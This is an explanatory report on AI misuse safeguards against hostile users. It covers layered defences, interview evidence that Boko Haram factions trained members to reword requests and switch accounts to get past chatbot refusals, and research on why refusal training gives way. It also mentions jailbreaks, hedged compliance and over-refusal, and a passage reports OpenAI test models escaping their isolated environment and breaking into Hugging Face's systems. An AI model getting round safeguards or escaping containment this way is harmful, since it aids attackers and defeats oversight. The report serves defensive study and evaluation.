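# Keeping AI Models and Agents Within Intended Behaviour When the User Is Hostile

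## Hostile users, intended behaviour and the layers of protection

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce answers, computer code and other writing on request. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer these models to the public through chat applications and to other businesses through programming interfaces. Most users want help with work, study or daily life, but a few, called hostile users, want help with something the company forbids, such as planning an attack. Hostile users range from lone individuals to organised militant groups like Boko Haram in Nigeria, whose use of AI models researchers have studied. They use the same models as everyone else, and their requests often look much like ordinary ones. A company's safeguards are the measures it uses to try to prevent, detect or limit this misuse while still serving its other customers.

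### What the developer intends

A model's intended behaviour is what its developer's published policies say it should do and refuse to do. The central document is the usage policy, the rules that every customer accepts. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective from November 20 prohibits terrorism or violence, the development, procurement or use of weapons, and attempts to circumvent the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about militant groups. It bans inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism, and providing material support to organisations or individuals associated with it. A fundraising letter for such a group would presumably break that rule even if it contained nothing dangerous.

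Both companies make exceptions. OpenAI grants particular partners case-by-case permission for uses it otherwise prohibits, and Anthropic runs programmes through which security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards. This practice, called verified access, gives fuller capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The same answer can therefore be intended for one user and forbidden for another, so its text alone doesn't show whether it was allowed. The rules also change over time, and OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021. In November 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead.

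A model that carries out a hostile user's instructions is obedient, but it is acting outside its developer's intended behaviour. A model can also depart from intended behaviour by declining requests that the policy allows, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that ChatGPT should refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but should still discuss violence with people who have factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons to ask. The hard cases are dual-use requests, whose answers help both legitimate and hostile users.

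### Three problems that need different remedies

In the hostile user problem, the harmful instruction comes from the person the model is serving. For example, a member of an armed group might open an account and ask a chatbot to help plan an ambush.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to sort her email. In one of the messages, a stranger has planted an instruction to forward confidential files, and the agent follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user is the victim, so banning her account would not stop the attacker.

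A model can also act outside its intended behaviour when no hostile person is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling this "rogue", arguing that the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had set them with a badly specified reward.

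From here on, this report is about the hostile user. Some tools, such as classifiers, help with more than one of these problems, but protecting against one does not protect against the others. For example, *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that developers do not design misuse safeguards to withstand a model that is trying to subvert them.

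### One request through a hosted model

A hosted model is one that people can reach only through a provider, which can log and filter what they do and withdraw their access. Suppose a man opens an account with such a provider and, after some weeks of ordinary use, asks for help planning an attack on a public building. Providers' designs differ, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the industry's own reports describe broadly the same obstacles.

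The provider checks his account before it handles his request. It can block banned users, close its service to some regions, and require proof of identity or purpose before it unlocks anything unusual. This man has asked for nothing unusual so far, so he gets the standard model with the standard safeguards. The account check has done little except link his later behaviour to a name, a payment method or at least a login.

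When he types the request, an input classifier scores it. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores text or internal activity for signs of misuse. If the score passes the provider's threshold, the system can block the request, end the session or queue the conversation for a person to read. Some harmless requests also pass the threshold, and Anthropic tells its users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated the policy.

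A request that gets past the classifier reaches the main model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model will probably refuse a blunt request for an attack plan, but a determined user will reword it. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The most useful kind to an attacker is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

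If the rewording works and the model begins to write, an output classifier scores the answer, in some systems while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. Disguising the question may help the user less here, because a usable plan tends to look like a plan however the question was worded.

The last layer of protection operates after the model has responded, when the user may already have the answer they wanted. OpenAI's automated systems search conversations and account behaviour for warning signs. Trained staff then review what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may look different beside earlier ones. If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. If conversations indicate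 an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found developers adopting it to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise explains that when one layer fails, the others may prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

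Extra layers of protection add less when they tend to miss the same requests. Suppose three layers each miss one hostile request in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a disguise good enough to pass the first layer passes each of the others half the time, one in forty gets through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is twenty-five times as many. Real disguises probably work on several layers at once, so multiplying the miss rates of separately tested safeguards understates how many hostile requests get through.

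A hostile user can also try again. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a user who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after fifty attempts, that chance is about 5 per cent. Account review therefore limits how often a user can test the other layers, in addition to catching individual conversations. This limit holds only if banned users cannot easily open new accounts.

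### The families of safeguards, and what survives publication

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts these measures into five families in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). The Forum usually calls them "mitigations", which it treats as a synonym for "safeguards" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

The classification is most useful for asking what happens when there is no provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers produced by training), so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. The AI Security Institute considers most protections "largely infeasible" once the weights are published. The table compares the Forum's families with that judgement.

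| Family | What the developer does | Where our attacker would meet it | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filters dangerous material out of the training data, or tries to remove the knowledge later | The model does not know the answer | Stays in the files, but users can put knowledge back |
| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to refuse | The model declines | Stays in the files, but users can train it away |
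| Detection and intervention | Runs classifiers, reviews flagged conversations, blocks or escalates | Input classifier, output classifier, later review | Gone, unless the person running the copy installs it |
| Access control | Verifies users, sets tiers of access, releases in stages | Account checks | Gone once anyone can download the files |
| Supporting ecosystem | Shares information and tools with governments and others who defend society | Outside the model, for example when a supplier screens his order | Remains |

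Four of the five obstacles the man faces are in the third and fourth rows, and he would face none of those four if he ran the model on his own computer. The only protection left would be what the developer trained into the model or kept out of it, and he would have direct access to the published files. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a small set of examples can undo refusals and may restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. Even a model that never learned a dangerous fact can use it if the user includes it in the request.

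A provider that learns of a new jailbreak can fix its hosted model for every user at once, and the AI Security Institute counts such maintenance as a safeguard in its own right. Open-weight models also lack this safeguard, because a hostile user has no reason to install a corrected version from the publisher.

Other classifications group safeguards differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which the research centre GovAI published in August 2026, lists five safeguards at three levels: data filtering and later training in the model, monitoring and access control in deployment, and evaluation before release in governance. The Forum treats evaluation as a way to check safeguards, not as a safeguard itself. Its scheme is more useful for thinking about hostile users, because a test before release stops them only if it changes what the developer releases or how.

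The Forum's report focuses on catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and models that act dangerously on their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the corresponding threshold at severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Much of what a militant group might want from a chatbot, such as propaganda or help with a smaller attack, falls below that threshold, but the usage policies still clearly forbid it. Evidence that a safeguard works against the catastrophic cases is therefore little reason to think it works against these requests, unless the developer has also applied it to them and tested it on them.

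### Three standards of success

People who ask whether a developer can keep a model within intended behaviour may have different tests in mind. The strictest is prevention, which requires that the model never give harmful help, so a single successful jailbreak fails it. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Ben Clifford's GovAI survey of the available methods, concluded that "none are wholly reliable", and the Forum likewise describes developers patching weaknesses as new attacks appear. A developer could come closer to prevention by refusing every dual-use request, but that would make the model less useful to the vaccine researchers and network defenders whose questions resemble an attacker's.

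A model that repeats what any library holds adds little harm, so harmfulness should be measured by uplift, which is what a model adds to a user's ability beyond what other available sources would give. The size of the uplift depends on which sources are chosen for comparison. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for whether a model gives a novice meaningful help. A hosted model can therefore count as giving large uplift even if an open-weight model already offers the same help today, although its uplift over today's tools would be close to nothing. The 2021 baseline suits a developer deciding how dangerous its model is, while a current baseline is better for working out what a particular safeguard on a particular model will prevent.

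Under a less strict standard, harmful help may be obtainable, but only with more time, money or skill than the attacker has. The Forum describes early attempts to estimate the remaining risk by combining measurements of how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard with expert estimates of who the attackers are, what resources they have and how long they would persist. The result depends on the attacker. A barrier that takes three weeks of skilled work to defeat stops an impulsive individual but may not stop an organisation that can assign people to the job. Universal jailbreaks matter so much under this standard because the effort of finding one is spread over many harmful answers. If a method takes effort *C* to find and yields *n* harmful answers, the effort per answer is *C*/*n*, and a group that receives the method from someone else needs almost no effort.

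The remaining standard is timely detection, which means that the provider notices the misuse soon enough for somebody to act. A system can meet it even after every other layer has failed, if detection, review and intervention together take less time than the hostile user needs to cause harm with the answer. A plot that someone discusses with a chatbot over two months leaves time to intervene, but malicious code that works immediately leaves hardly any. Detection also requires someone who can monitor how the model is used, and open-weight models differ most in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, found misuse of these models harder to prevent and to trace.

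The same event can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose the man with the attack plan gets a usable answer after three weeks of trying, a reviewer reads the conversation the next morning, and the police reach him before he acts. The safeguards failed at prevention but succeeded at timely detection. The result is mixed on how much effort they demand of an attacker, because they would have stopped someone with only one week to spend but did not stop him.

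## What militant groups have done with AI models

The hostile users whom a researcher has studied most closely belonged to Boko Haram. The insurgency, now in its seventeenth year, has killed more than 35,000 people and displaced over two million, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. Its two rival factions in north-east Nigeria are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

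Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, she said almost a decade of work on the case had given her this access. She published her report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Until then, experts had mostly inferred militants' use of AI from traces in forums and Telegram groups, and had concluded that it served propaganda and recruitment. Those traces were likely to miss other uses, such as asking a model about a jammed weapon, because militants don't make them public as they do propaganda.

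### An AI service inside an armed group

The former members said they began using chatbots in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The factions held paid subscriptions to several platforms, so much of this use went through hosted models, where the providers' safeguards could apply.

In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former ISWAP members describe repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025 in which foreign operatives trained the group to use AI models. One session gathered about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers handed out laptops with encryption software and virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from. They also set up accounts, taught commanders how to word questions and get round refusals, and gave follow-up help. Different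 jihadist contacts trained JAS. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups through the same channels that have long spread weapons skills and battlefield tactics.

Both factions then created specialist units. A former JAS commander described one with 23 people working in a solar-powered room, according to an Al Jazeera article available as Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026). The units' staff included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command and managed the subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed their questions to a commander or the unit, which sent back answers.

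This division of labour makes the capability hard to destroy, since it doesn't depend on what any one member knows. It also means that people who understand weapons see the model's answers before the fighters do. Chatbots sometimes give wrong answers confidently, and an experienced bomb-maker can reject an error that a novice may not notice, then ask again.

### What they asked for

A former ISWAP commander told Juelich that the group mostly used AI for weapons, surveillance and attack plans. Before operations, members asked it about captured equipment they did not recognise and weapons that did not work. NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* describes a case in which a fighter wore a camera into battle, and a commander at the base uploaded the footage to ChatGPT and relayed new instructions to the front. After failed attacks, the units asked it what had gone wrong. One former fighter said that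 his side had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending 20 was sometimes better.

Some of these requests would have looked innocent. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that after a trench stopped an assault on a military base, the group asked how to make its motorcycles jump such obstacles. It described the motorcycles and the distance, got a list of steps, altered the motorcycles and practised. The group could have got that answer without mentioning a military base, and a stunt rider might have asked the same question.

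Other requests plainly violated the developers' policies. Former members said they had asked for help designing explosives and planning attacks. The most serious claims come from the roughly ten of Juelich's 27 interviewees who discussed AI and explosives with her. She found that the groups' use of AI was still conventional, although some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons.

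### Refusals and blocked accounts

The chatbots sometimes refused questions about weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning, but former members described these refusals as manageable. Trained users disguised their requests as legitimate projects and asked their outside trainers for help when that failed. If a provider blocked an account, or an account seemed risky, they moved to another. The groups also compared answers from different platforms to find the most useful, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Boko Haram now prompts AI?*. In NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, Daniel Byman of Georgetown University said that terrorist groups in general switch in the same way.

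A former ISWAP commander told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on." This seems to conflict with the accounts of refusals, unless he meant that the group eventually got its answers. If so, the safeguards caused the group some delay and extra effort. Nobody knows how much, and that is what a developer would most want to know.

OpenAI told the New York Times, which first reported the study, that the fighters' actions violated its policies. Google and Anthropic said that their models contained protections designed to refuse dangerous requests. These replies are consistent with everything the former members described, since users can break policies and protections can fail. They don't establish how often these users got past the protections.

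### How much weight the testimony can bear

Premium Times reviewed the 93-page report and found that many of its central claims could not be independently verified. The report contains no platform records, forensic evidence or technical data linking Boko Haram to the services named. Juelich acknowledged this difficulty and said she could not determine whether AI had measurably improved the group's capabilities, only that former members believed it had.

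Chat logs would have shown how a user worded a request, which version of a model answered, whether it refused first and whether the answer was correct. Interviews depend on memory for these details, sometimes at second hand. In one of the most quoted statements, a former member said that the group's explosions had become bigger after AI told them which chemicals to use, but he also said that "they studied it". Study, practice and AI advice may all have contributed, and his account doesn't show how much each did.

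Defectors may also slant their accounts to please an interviewer, or to attribute their side's successes to something other than their own skill. The 27 are not a random sample of fighters, so the figure of ten out of 27 cannot be generalised to the whole movement.

On the other hand, members of two rival factions, trained by different people, described much the same arrangement of outside instructors, specialist units and restricted access. Unless they compared stories after leaving, their accounts would probably not match so closely if no such arrangement existed. The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence that the factions used chatbots in an organised way. They are weaker evidence of the content of any particular chatbot answer, and they can't establish how many attacks would have failed without such answers.

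Published accounts also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and Modern Ghana puts the most recent in mid-2025. But Juelich, who conducted the interviews, wrote in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that they took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, which agrees with Premium Times' reading of the report. The earlier dates are probably those of the events the interviewees described. ADF Magazine reported that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, and Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026) places most of what they described in 2023 and 2024. If ADF Magazine is right about when they left, what they said about training sessions in 2025 is hearsay.

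Developers have replaced the models and many of the safeguards since 2024. Juelich did not assess whether the same tactics would work now, so a developer can fairly object that she documented the failure of an old product.

Newer evidence makes that objection less reassuring. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had got round the restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained information on making explosives and attacking infrastructure. Law enforcement officials who reviewed the material considered it technically feasible, according to Rediff's *US Report Flags ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Over Terror Attack Risks*. The companies replied that the investigators had tested older versions in spring 2026 and that safeguards had improved since. That may well be true, but a company can give the same reply to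 almost any published test, because checking and publishing take months. The spring 2026 versions were also about two years newer than most of those that former Boko Haram members had used.

### Efficiency or transformation

The sceptical view is that AI speeds up what terrorists already do without changing what they are capable of. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, which works to disrupt terrorist activity online, gave a version of this view in ADF Magazine (2026), five months before Juelich's report. He said that terrorists were using AI to accelerate existing activities, and that his organisation's research had predicted this.

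Much historical evidence supports this view. Terrorists have usually preferred weapons that are cheap, reliable and close at hand. While governments worried about weapons of mass destruction and then about crippling cyberattacks, attackers used knives and vehicles, and nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The new technologies that terrorists adopted fastest were mostly for communication, such as social media and livestreaming. A model's advice also does little to solve the physical difficulties of an attack, such as obtaining materials and handling them without an accident. And each question to a hosted model leaves a record with a company that may pass it to the police.

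Juelich's interviews have seriously weakened an argument sceptics could still make in May 2026, that there was hardly any evidence of militants using AI for operations. The interviews do not refute the sceptics' main claim, because she does not argue that AI enabled any attack that Boko Haram could not otherwise have carried out. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, interpreted the interviews similarly. He called AI a "force multiplier", which improves these groups' existing capabilities and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

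Yet efficiency can matter a great deal to the victims of an attack. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, Broekaret and Clarke found that AI only moderately raises the severity of likely scenarios such as operational planning, but that small gains can compound over time. Suppose an attack requires five separate steps to go right, each with a 60 per cent chance. It then succeeds about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). If better advice raises each chance to 70 per cent, the attack succeeds about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), more than twice as often. In practice the steps won't be independent, and AI will help with some far more than others. Juelich makes a related argument about drones. Former members said that AI played an important part in learning to arm them, which suggests that a series of modest improvements can give the group an ability it did not have before.

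CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* adds that AI lets smaller groups do work that used to need more people, expertise and money. Boko Haram's units show how little infrastructure this takes. Only about 13 per cent of people in neighbouring Chad were online in 2025, but such limited access hardly hinders chatbot use by a group that sends its questions through one room with solar panels.

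If the sceptics are right that militants prefer familiar weapons, most of militants' requests to AI models will be about those weapons, which strengthens the case for putting effort into safeguards against ordinary violence. Breaking Defense (2026) published a complaint that AI laboratories have hired staff and funded outside work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but have done relatively little about conventional ones, even though explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack.

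### Cases outside Nigeria

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). One case that Tech Against Terrorism has publicised is the explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand.

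These figures show that attackers use AI, but not that AI caused 70 deaths or any other particular number. The tracker collects cases because AI was involved, and it has no comparison group of similar plots without AI. It counts deaths from whole attacks, in which a chatbot may have done anything from solving a technical problem to tidying someone's prose. Help with prose does not make a weapon more dangerous. In May 2025, for example, a 16-year-old in the Finnish town of Pirkkala wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help and then stabbed classmates at his school with a knife.

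Ordinary adoption would also make the count rise. If a third of the population used chatbots for everyday research, about a third of attackers probably would too, and the count would grow each year even if chatbots didn't make them more capable. Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore made a similar prediction in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). He expected many more attacks to involve AI, but doubted that AI would make attacks more numerous overall or more successful.

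The tracker may undercount plots that involved AI, since it covers only public cases and security agencies often do not release what they find on suspects' devices. Court cases are the most likely source of evidence that AI made a difference to a plot, because prosecutors increasingly have the chat logs that Juelich lacked. A log in which a plotter is stuck for weeks, gets an answer from a model and then moves forward would be far stronger evidence than another case in the tracker.

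### The search-engine objection

Bomb-making instructions were available long before chatbots, and Dass and other experts say a would-be terrorist can still find them fairly easily online. If so, a chatbot that repeats them gives little extra help, and a safeguard that blocks the answer sends the user to another website.

Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he argues that models let people who lacked time, resources or ability get much further, much faster, and that having a coach is quite different from finding a bomb-making manual. Juelich's interviews offer some support for this. Fighters could tell a chatbot what materials they had and ask follow-up questions when they ran into trouble, so the answers suited their situation. Former members said bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to it whenever they had a problem.

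A page of search results can't respond in that way. It is harder to say how much difference this makes. A model's coaching helps only if its advice is right often enough, and an armed group with foreign instructors and experienced bomb-makers already has human coaches. The uplift might therefore be greater for an isolated teenager with nobody to ask. But a specialist will ask better questions and recognise a bad answer, and so may get more out of the model. The objection is strongest for fixed facts, which a search engine supplies almost as well, and weakest for help with a particular device or plan that isn't working. Developers who check a model's answers only for forbidden facts could miss the help that adds most.

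In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a biology laboratory, some with access to AI models and others with the internet alone. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, the trial could show whether AI caused a large difference in results, which interviews cannot do. It found no significant difference, as we would expect if the search-engine objection is right.

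The null result is evidence against a large benefit from AI, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate gain that would still be useful. Suppose one novice in twenty can complete a difficult task without AI. A trial with about 76 people in each group would probably detect an increase to one in five with AI, but it would miss an increase to one in ten about four times out of five.

The null result also comes from models of mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. A later model might explain a failed step better, read a photograph of the experiment more accurately or make fewer mistakes, and no comparable laboratory trial has yet tested novices with the models of 2026. Juelich quotes Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, as finding that on some military and intelligence tasks models could do what only scarce,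 highly trained experts had done before. That finding describes what models can do in a test and doesn't replace a trial of what people can do with them, but it is a reason not to assume that a null result for one generation of models will hold for the next.

### The attacker that safeguards must withstand

Unlike the novice volunteers in the laboratory trial, the people Juelich described had specialist colleagues, lessons from outsiders and years to improve. She argues that developers should test their safeguards against such groups, which share methods, receive coaching, try again after refusals and move between accounts.

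A test can easily leave out all these advantages. An evaluator who sends a harmful question once and records a refusal learns only how the model responds to an untrained user who gives up. A trained user starts with wording that has worked before, tries again if it fails, and asks someone who has got further if he runs out of ideas. If his account is blocked and the unit has others, he can switch to one of those.

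Because trainers pass on working jailbreaks, most members never have to find one themselves. The developer should therefore ask how long the network's most skilled member needs to find a jailbreak, and how quickly everyone else can then get it. A test that averages the results of many beginners working separately measures neither of these times.

A lone sympathiser outside the camps in Nigeria can also gain some of an armed group's advantages by joining an online channel, without meeting a trainer. Tech Against Terrorism's researchers infiltrated a pro-Islamic State technical forum where supporters taught one another how to use AI and get past its restrictions. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found extremists on messaging channels exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

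A realistic test would give a team of red-teamers, people authorised to attack the safeguards, the same resources as a militant group. The team would have weeks to work, several accounts, known jailbreaks to start from and at least one member who can tell whether an answer is any good. The developer would count the test as a failure if any member got usable help. It should also record when its staff first noticed the attack, because being organised has disadvantages for attackers too. A unit that handles a whole faction's questions sends many of them through a few accounts, which can make it easier to detect, and one fix to a hosted model can defeat a method that a whole network has learned.

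## Refusal training and where it gives way

The refusals that former Boko Haram members learned to get round probably came mostly from the models' training. A language model trained only to predict text will continue almost any text, including a request for an attack plan. Developers then train it further to refuse some requests. This makes harmful answers less likely but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, and rewording the request may still bring it out.

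### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training starts with examples that pair a request with the answer the developer would prefer. For instance, a request for help poisoning a neighbour goes with a short refusal, and a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix goes with a helpful reply. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the preferred answer more likely. Without the harmless examples, the model could learn to over-refuse, turning down anything that mentions poison.

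In *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic says it wants its model, Claude, to decline to help with malicious code, fraud or plans to hurt people, but still be able to discuss sensitive subjects with care.

Writing training examples by hand is slow, so researchers now often have other models do it. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) started from 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 that only look harmful. It used a single model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, to generate further examples, judge them and write the preferred answers. If that model misjudges some kind of request, the mistake will probably pass its own check and end up in the training data.

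Examples cover only a small part of what users will ask. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. The scores usually come from a reward model. To train it, the developer has people choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to give scores that predict their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the difference between the two scores. An answer that scores two points higher should therefore win about 88 per cent of the time.

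Training then changes the model so as to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β is a number the developer chooses. The second term stops the model from losing its general abilities or drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It also limits how much the safety training can change.

In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which replaced the human comparisons about harmfulness with judgements from a model that applied a list of written principles. The model being trained still had to infer the rules from which of its answers scored well.

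*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a way to teach rules directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The developer gives the model requests together with the relevant parts of the written policy, and the model works out which rules apply and then answers. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developer discards the poor ones. The developer then deletes the policy from the remaining requests and trains the model on those requests, along with the reasoning and answers. The model learns to recall the rules because it must reproduce the reasoning without seeing the policy. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, with a grader that scores answers against the policy. OpenAI hid the reasoning from this grader so that the training would not reward reasoning that merely looked good.

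Suppose someone asks how quickly a certain poison acts. A model trained only on examples will respond according to how closely the question resembles those it has seen, whereas one trained by deliberative alignment can first consider the policy's distinctions, such as whether the question is factual and whether anything earlier in the conversation suggests a victim. OpenAI reported that the method reduced both successful jailbreaks and over-refusals, even though changes that reduce one often increase the other. But the model can reason only from what it has been told, so a false story that fits the policy may still get a harmful answer.

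### Why trained refusals give way

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two explanations of why jailbreaks work that researchers still use. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful as well as to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean failing badly at something else the model has learned to do.

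Their other explanation, "mismatched generalisation", is that safety training covers less than the model can understand. A model first learns from an enormous range of languages, formats and subjects, but developers write refusal examples for only a small part of that range. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in a rare language that is unlike any request it has learned to refuse. The three researchers warned that making models larger would not solve this, because larger models understand a wider range of unusual requests.

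Developers can address mismatched generalisation by adding training examples for the gaps they know about. Competing objectives are harder to remove, because training a model to refuse whenever it is in doubt also makes it refuse harmless requests.

Qi and colleagues added a more mechanical explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The researchers compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Refusals tend to begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and even a model with no safety training will usually go on to refuse after that opening. Safety training therefore produced refusals mainly by making the opening phrase likely. If an attacker got the answer to begin differently,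 the model was unlikely to return to a refusal later.

### What developers changed

Qi and colleagues proposed fixing this with training examples in which an answer starts to give harmful help, then breaks off and refuses. These examples teach the model that it can still refuse partway through. Reasoning before answering also helps, because the decision whether to refuse then depends less on the answer's opening words.

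OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method it called safe completions. Earlier training focused on whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it. Safe completions instead scores the content of the answer, so the model can give general information and leave out details that would help someone do harm. This suits dual-use requests better than a choice between full compliance and refusal. It also makes refusals harder to count, because a partial answer is neither.

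Researchers have also tried safety training at other stages and on other kinds of text. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes teaching safety between a model's initial training and its final tuning, so that safety becomes one of the model's basic abilities. *X-Teaming* (2025) reports that safety training on whole conversations can improve resistance to attacks spread over several messages.

These changes have not closed the gaps that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models refused unsafe requests less often in most of the ten African languages tested than in English translation, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions. Mismatched generalisation predicts this, and it matters for misuse by groups such as Boko Haram, many of whose members speak Hausa or Kanuri. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers' own refusal detector counted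 more refusals in the African languages than the detector they compared it with. They suggest that theirs could process more of each text.

The language gap also does not appear in every setting. Petersen, in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, reports that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL found that agents completed harmful tasks at similar rates in all seven languages tested.

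Models can also refuse less often when a developer gives them tools or builds them into agents. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, refused less when they used tools, though its researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the models might have contributed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that refusal rates shifted when the same models were built into agents for scientific work. Several of the largest increases in successful attacks coincided with fewer explicit refusals. A company that builds a product on someone else's model therefore can't assume that the refusal rate its supplier measured still applies.

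### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Most of this research uses general collections of harmful requests, in which terrorism is one subject among many. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced what the organisation calls the first benchmark built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. The organisation itself paid for the work.

The organisation listed about 150 ways in which terrorists might misuse AI and tested 26 of them in this first run. It questioned 27 models, 23 open-weight and four hosted, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The models ranged from small ones to large flagships. The researchers asked each question once, with no follow-up and no jailbreak, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. In different versions of the questions, the user stated a harmful purpose, gave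 no purpose or claimed to be a researcher.

The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal or a warning about the danger and then supplied the content anyway. This behaviour, labelled "hedged compliance" in the benchmark, was the most common response after full refusal. A grader who read only the openings would have counted these responses as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72 per cent.

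Hedged compliance resembles what Qi and colleagues found, since the model has learned to start a refusal but not to withhold the content. *Safety Mid-Training* deals with the measurement problem by instructing its grader to count a response as a refusal only if the model declines and does not deliver the content.

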